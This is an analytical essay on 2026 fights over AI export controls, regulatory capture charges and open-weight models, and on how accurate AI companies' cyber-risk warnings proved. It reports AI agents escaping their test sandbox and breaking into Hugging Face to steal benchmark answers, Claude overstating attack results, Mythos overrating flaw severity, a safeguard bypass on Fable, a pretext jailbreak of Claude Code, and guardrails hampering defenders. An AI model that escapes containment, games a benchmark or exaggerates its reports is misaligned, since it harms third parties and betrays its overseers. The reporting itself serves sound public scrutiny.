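On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government imposed the controls after researchers found a way round the safeguards on Fable, the version of Mythos built for wider release. According to *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic said the bypass unlocked only some of Mythos' hacking ability, and Amodei reportedly refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. More than 100 independent security experts called for an end to the controls, arguing that other models already offered the same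 capabilities. The government relaxed the controls on Mythos on 26 June and lifted those on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Fable returned on 1 July.

Some people in government and the industry thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. An administration official told Politico that a company can't tell everyone its product "might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reports that LeCun accused Amodei of fearmongering and said Amodei was getting what he deserved. In April, Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, had already mocked the way it promoted Mythos, comparing it to announcing a bomb.

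The *Financial Times* tried to measure the difference in tone between Anthropic and OpenAI by counting words in their official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026, including those by their chief executives. Anthropic and Amodei used terms about risk, regulation and safety about 5 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Anthropic used "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times, while OpenAI used them 30 and 10 times.

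The gap is too wide to be sampling error, but the counts establish less about the ban than its critics suggest. Mythos finds flaws in software, and "vulnerability" is the ordinary word for one, so some of those 128 uses may just describe the product. Word counts also can't show whether a warning was exaggerated or why the Commerce Department acted. Sacks said the government acted reluctantly, because Anthropic had played down the bypass, which would mean that too little alarm about one specific problem led to the ban.

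The commercial effects were bad for Anthropic. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, found that many more American businesses were talking about open models as a fallback. If Anthropic's warnings were meant to keep customers away from open models, they helped do the opposite.

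A bid for regulatory capture can fail, so a bad outcome for Anthropic doesn't rule one out. At about the time of the order, Anthropic was proposing that the government have the power to block releases that failed independent safety tests. But it wanted a legal process with published standards, whereas the order was improvised. LeCun opposed the order even though he thought Anthropic had invited it. Kitson reports that he told a Paris trade fair he accepted safety measures but not "blocking the spread of knowledge".

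### The July fight over open-weight models

The next dispute was about open models. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes Sacks blaming "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" for the controls he thought would lose America the AI race.

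Within days officials were again discussing limits on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from the previous year, including a trade blacklist and an order making American hosts liable for security breaches. Officials who feared harm to innovation had blocked them all. One unnamed source close to the administration said that leading laboratories "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If true, this is the most direct evidence of intent in the dispute, but the source is anonymous and "allies" could mean almost anyone.

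OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, as head of strategic futures in June, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. In July, Ball argued that the government should create regulatory uncertainty around Chinese open-weight models. This would work without a ban, because a company's lawyers may advise against using a model that the government might later penalise. Ball retracted the argument after objections from LeCun and from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026).

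Sacks took the other side, writing on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition" and had "laid their cards on the table". Ball's proposal supports him on that point, because it treats uncertainty about the law as a weapon against competitors. It gives much weaker support to the charge about danger warnings, because part of Ball's case was economic and didn't depend on fear of AI. He argued that cheap open models would undermine the investment that pays for frontier research, and that China was using them as aggressive exports. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies, also on economic grounds, that customers who switch to a cheaper model have decided that the better one isn't worth the extra money.

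It is also unclear whether Ball spoke for OpenAI. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that he had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

On 24 July Huang published Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose 25 signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that a prohibition would be the wrong response because defenders need capable models too and a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They also defend distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, and ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power,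 for which Nvidia sells the chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that none of the first 25 signatories of the letter sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, after people had noticed their absence. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) carries a longer list that includes Amazon. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), there were 235 signatories by 2 August, and Anthropic was not among them. A late signature under public pressure is weak evidence of what a company wants, but OpenAI and Google did sign a request that a company seeking a ban would have had good reason to refuse.

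The open-model side won the immediate argument. In early August the White House finished a framework under which companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text, which the White House did not plan to publish, states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. So the leading closed laboratories took on a burden that their open competitors avoided. Measures aimed specifically at Chinese models remained possible.

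### Anthropic's three proposals

Amodei answered the critics on 27 July. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In Anthropic's statement, he asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against "industrial-scale" distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from testing.

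Critics replied that these measures would have much the same effect as a ban. Techdirt (2026), a technology-policy blog that favours open systems, calls the distillation proposal pure protection from cheaper competitors, since testing would catch a dangerous model however its developer had built it. That argument doesn't address Amodei's stated reason, which is to stop the Chinese government catching up with the United States, whether or not anyone releases the weights. A stronger objection comes from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, whose *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that Anthropic sells its models to the American government, so the company's argument is about which state should hold the capability. The firm accepts that this may be good American policy but says it "is not a safety argument". Anthropic also has a direct commercial interest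 in limiting distillation, having told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had distilled its models on a record scale.

The question is harder to answer for testing. Mishcon de Reya thinks exempting small developers is the right structure, but warns that a rich laboratory can absorb the costs more easily and that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone. In August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks answered that a "DMV for AI" would create long queues and that China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn thinks restaurants and carmakers compete well enough under safety rules, even though large chains find the rules easier to follow.

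The exemptions protect a start-up building on a modest model, but not a developer trying to release open weights near the frontier, the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear. An open model would also face a stricter test in practice. A closed model can pass because its maker's filters block dangerous requests, but users can remove an open model's filters, so a sensible examiner would have to test it without them. The stricter test would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would still favour Anthropic.

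Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. Until then, an American rule could hold back American open developers while Moonshot kept publishing weights that anyone in America could download. The rule would then bring much of the commercial benefit of regulatory capture but little of the safety, though Amodei could propose his plan without wanting that result.

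### The accusers' interests

The people making the charge have as much to gain from the rules they prefer. LeCun still worked at Meta in July 2024, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so open release did not undercut its revenue as it would for closed providers. LeCun has kept the same view since leaving, which suggests that he believes it.

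Andreessen Horowitz led a 2023 funding round for Mistral, a French company that develops open-weight models and lobbied against strict rules for them in the EU's AI Act. But the firm has also invested in OpenAI, so it would profit from the cartel that Andreessen warned about.

Nvidia gains when more organisations run models on their own machines. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, which makes users of open models more valuable to Nvidia as future customers. Amodei's first proposal would also reduce Nvidia's sales in China. But Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Huang's attacks on AI doomsayers also hit a company in which Nvidia has a stake.

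Political spending is better evidence of what each side wants from legislators. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the midterms. It favours a single national framework over state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. According to Forlini, Brockman also gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's political action committee. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

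Anthropic's gift is an attempt to buy influence over AI rules, as the capture charge predicts. But the other side had several times more money, much of it from Andreessen's firm, which made the charge famous, and from Brockman, the president of OpenAI, one of the companies accused. Brockman's donations are personal and don't prove what OpenAI wants. Still, he spent a great deal to defeat politicians who proposed strict regulation, which would be odd if OpenAI's warnings were part of a plan to win it.

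## Have the companies' warnings proved accurate?

The companies' warnings have a mixed record, but they have become more accurate as the models have improved. OpenAI's alarm about GPT-2 in 2019 came years too early, and Anthropic's 2025 report on AI-run espionage left out the evidence outsiders needed to check it. Anthropic's 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview has held up well on what the model could do, but less well on how many serious flaws the model had found.

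### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs of English. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure it was right. It then released larger versions in stages while watching for misuse, and published the largest in November.

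Outsiders could check this warning better than most later ones because they had the intermediate versions and, from that August, a copy of the full model that two graduate students at Brown University had trained and released. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10, and the second largest, which anyone could already download by then, scored 6.72. OpenAI was therefore holding back an improvement of 0.19 points in credibility. When it finally released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

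LeCun has a point when he cites GPT-2 as a false alarm, though the kind of misuse OpenAI described did occur with better models. In 2024 the company reported that five covert influence operations had used its products, though none had gained much of an audience that way. But GPT-2 is a poor example of a plot to outlaw open models, because OpenAI eventually published the weights. When it kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, it gave commercial as well as safety reasons.

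### The espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. The attackers had told the model it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. It also conceded that Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

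Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator who wants AI regulation, wrote on X that AI would "destroy us" sooner than people think unless Congress acted. LeCun replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". He said they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic's report on the attack was poorly suited to that purpose, because the attackers had used a closed model. Anthropic could argue that it caught them only because it could monitor its own service, but its safeguards had failed to prevent the attack from starting.

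Security researchers had a more concrete complaint, that Anthropic published no technical traces of the attack, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. Companies that expose a hacking group normally publish these so that others can search their own systems for them. Anthropic did not name the victims either, so outsiders could not confirm the 80 to 90% figure. That figure also depends on what counts as work, because someone who picks the targets and approves each break-in performs few of the steps but makes most of the important decisions. Anthropic also had to correct its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

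Later cases make the report more believable without confirming its numbers. In February 2026 Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, said that a Russian-speaking criminal of modest skill had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The criminal mostly relied on weak passwords and moved on from well-defended targets. ProPublica reported that by July some hackers were automating attacks with AI and appeared to be using tools like Mythos to find weaknesses, although it was unclear whether anyone had exploited a flaw that Mythos had found. The public evidence suggests that many AI-assisted attacks still succeed because of ordinary carelessness by their targets.

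### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers without security training had set it to work overnight and found a complete, working attack in the morning. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before other models had similar abilities. Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing. A restricted release can both give defenders a head start and make the product famous.

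Carlini and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, admitted that outsiders would struggle to verify some of their claims, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of its unreleased reports. These would let anyone confirm later that the company had the reports in April, but not whether the reports were any good.

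One of the most striking statistics comes from a test on an old version of Firefox. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model had found, and five attempts per group to turn them into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues reported 181 successes for Mythos. Anthropic explained in the longer system card that almost all of these relied on the same two bugs, and that it had repeated the test without them. The card shows the results as charts, and hugobowne lists the percentages in *Firefox 147*. The main figure, 72.4%, matches the company's count of 181 successes in 250 attempts.

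| Model | Full attack, all bugs | Full attack, two bugs removed | Full or partial, all bugs | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

The fall to 4.4% seriously qualifies the result, because most of Mythos's 181 successes repeated the same two break-ins. Anthropic had also removed Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the bugs. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and Mythos still made partial progress on the remaining bugs about 85% of the time.

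ExploitBench, a later benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, addresses the two-bug problem more directly. It uses 41 separate flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, with that engine's own sandbox switched on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos achieved full code execution with 21 of them. No other model succeeded with any of the flaws using the same tools, though one succeeded with two using proprietary tools. Anthropic supported the benchmark's development and ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's makers verified the results.

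The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that doesn't sell AI, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that it thought a person would need 20 hours to take over. Mythos completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. But nobody was defending the network, and Mythos wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

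A month later a newer version completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was improving on a similar scale. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both companies' models had "substantially exceeded" AISI's February estimate that hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. The alarm was therefore about a real change, though Anthropic's models were not the only ones improving.

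### What software makers found

The people who had to repair the flaws are useful witnesses because false alarms waste their time. In mid-May an engineer at a Microsoft meeting asked whether Mythos had lived up to Anthropic's hype, and a manager answered yes, according to a recording that ProPublica viewed. In April alone the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Another manager said the bugs were "not profound and exotic, but they're real", and that many were exploitable. Microsoft has agreed to invest in Anthropic, so a public endorsement would count for little, but the managers were speaking in a private meeting about a backlog.

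Microsoft also patched more bugs. It fixed more than 200 in June, which industry experts called a record, and more than 600 in July. ProPublica's figures don't show how many of those were found with Mythos, so they are consistent with the warning but don't prove it.

Mozilla provides a clearer comparison. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that it fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox after working with the older Opus 4.6, then 271 after an early trial of Mythos. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*. It had also improved the software around the model, which could run code and discard any suspected bug that didn't reproduce, so the new model may not account for the whole increase. The number of bugs and the speed of finding them were new, but Mozilla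 said it had seen none that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Mythos produced much less impressive results for Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free data-transfer tool that a great deal of other software relies on. It reported five vulnerabilities in curl, one of which was real, and in May he called the hype around the model "primarily marketing", as quoted by bubbles.town. Anthropic's scanning service sent him 45 more reports in November. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team accepted five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He doesn't know which model Anthropic used for the second batch. Many people had also already searched curl with other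 AI tools, so Mythos may have had more to find in less experienced or less careful projects.

Anthropic's overall counts also show the model tending to overrate severity. In April, reviewers hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, who know their own code. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, and the maintainers put 51.3% there. The samples differ, but agreement was lower among judges who were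 more independent of Anthropic.

Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that maintainers had fixed only 202, or 0.8%, of Anthropic's 26,153 claimed findings after nearly five months. Only about a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, and roughly 8% of those had a recorded fix. The total is low mostly because checking and repairing software is slow, a problem Anthropic had described in May. That doesn't excuse the company's inconsistent records, which showed 421 fixes on its dashboard but 202 in its public ledger. The security technologist Bruce Schneier had already complained about the missing details in June, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'".

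### Fort's replication

Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding flaws, published what became the best-known challenge to Mythos. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight, on code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, or units of text.

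But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Fort had shown them where to look. He isolated the faulty function and explained which part of the input an outsider could control, whereas Mythos had started from the whole program. The difference is a little smaller than it sounds, since Anthropic's set-up ranked a program's files by how promising they looked and sent each copy of the model to a different file. Still, finding one faulty function among thousands is a large part of the job.

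A reader then asked Fort how the models responded to the repaired code, so he ran six of them three times on each version. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. A flag was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present, the same weak likelihood ratio as the exaggerating company's warning in the earlier example. Only one model was right in every run. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, that model was the only one of eight to identify the whole problem, and another described the code as robust.

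None of the models built a working attack either, and that was the ability Anthropic said worried it most. Building an attack means writing code that exploits a flaw, which is a further step after finding it. Fort's models suggested plausible methods, but he didn't test them, and he wrote that the experiment did not show that open models could do the whole job alone.

His result still partly weakens Anthropic's case. If cheap models can do much of the analysis once a good system has narrowed the search, Mythos was less exceptional than the announcement implied, and withholding it from the public did less to improve safety. But the result also supports Anthropic's broader warning that these abilities were about to spread. Critics who cite it to show that Mythos was nothing special can't also use it to dismiss the danger unless they argue that defenders will gain more than attackers from cheap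 flaw-finding. Fort argues something close to that. He wants many more organisations to scan their software with existing models, which would also benefit AISLE.

### How far open-weight models had caught up

Measurements later in 2026 support the prediction of rapid spread. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that has done commissioned work for OpenAI, estimated the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

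Later that month Epoch also tested whether AI could build attacks, which Fort had not done. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before most users receive the update, and a careful reader can tell from a fix where the flaw was. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Working from a fix is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, but anyone watching Mozilla's public code would have the same fixes to work from.

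Anthropic forecast in May that models at Mythos' level would be widely available within six to twelve months. If open-weight models lag by six or seven months, counting from April, they would reach that level in the last months of 2026. Neither AISI nor Epoch showed that open-weight models had reached it, but the forecast looks reasonable. The Australian security writer Tom Uren concluded by June that progress in open models made the debate over restricting Mythos "moot". That is a strong practical argument against relying on restrictions, and in making it he accepts the companies' description of the danger.

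### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with problems based on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 flaws that developers had already fixed. To test this, it had made the models less likely to refuse. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions, which spanned about four and a half days.

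The intrusion is hard to dismiss as publicity. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had opposed restrictions on them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

OpenAI's own account gives good support to LeCun's reading that the agents did what people had asked of them inside leaky containment. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a system that stores software packages, but the company had seen two signs of trouble with that system before the attack. OpenAI's technical report records that agents had used Artifactory to pass messages to one another in May, and had compromised it and caused an outage in early July. The SANS Internet Storm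 Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also treats most of the lessons as old ones, starting with the need to isolate anything that runs code.

Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack, but LeCun's explanation covers only how the agents got out. OpenAI had asked them to solve hacking problems, and they broke into another company to do it, which nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI had weakened the agents' refusals, the episode is poor evidence of how its public products behave. It is much better evidence that capable agents may pursue a goal by means their operators never intended, and that a leading company can fail to contain them.

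The defence also gave open-model advocates an argument. When Hugging Face tried to use American models against the attack, their safeguards got in the way, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Sacks wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security", and Willison (2026), an independent software developer, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. Anthropic already lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards, which could help a company in Hugging Face's position if it had obtained approval before the attack. Anyone can run an open-weight model without approval, including attackers.
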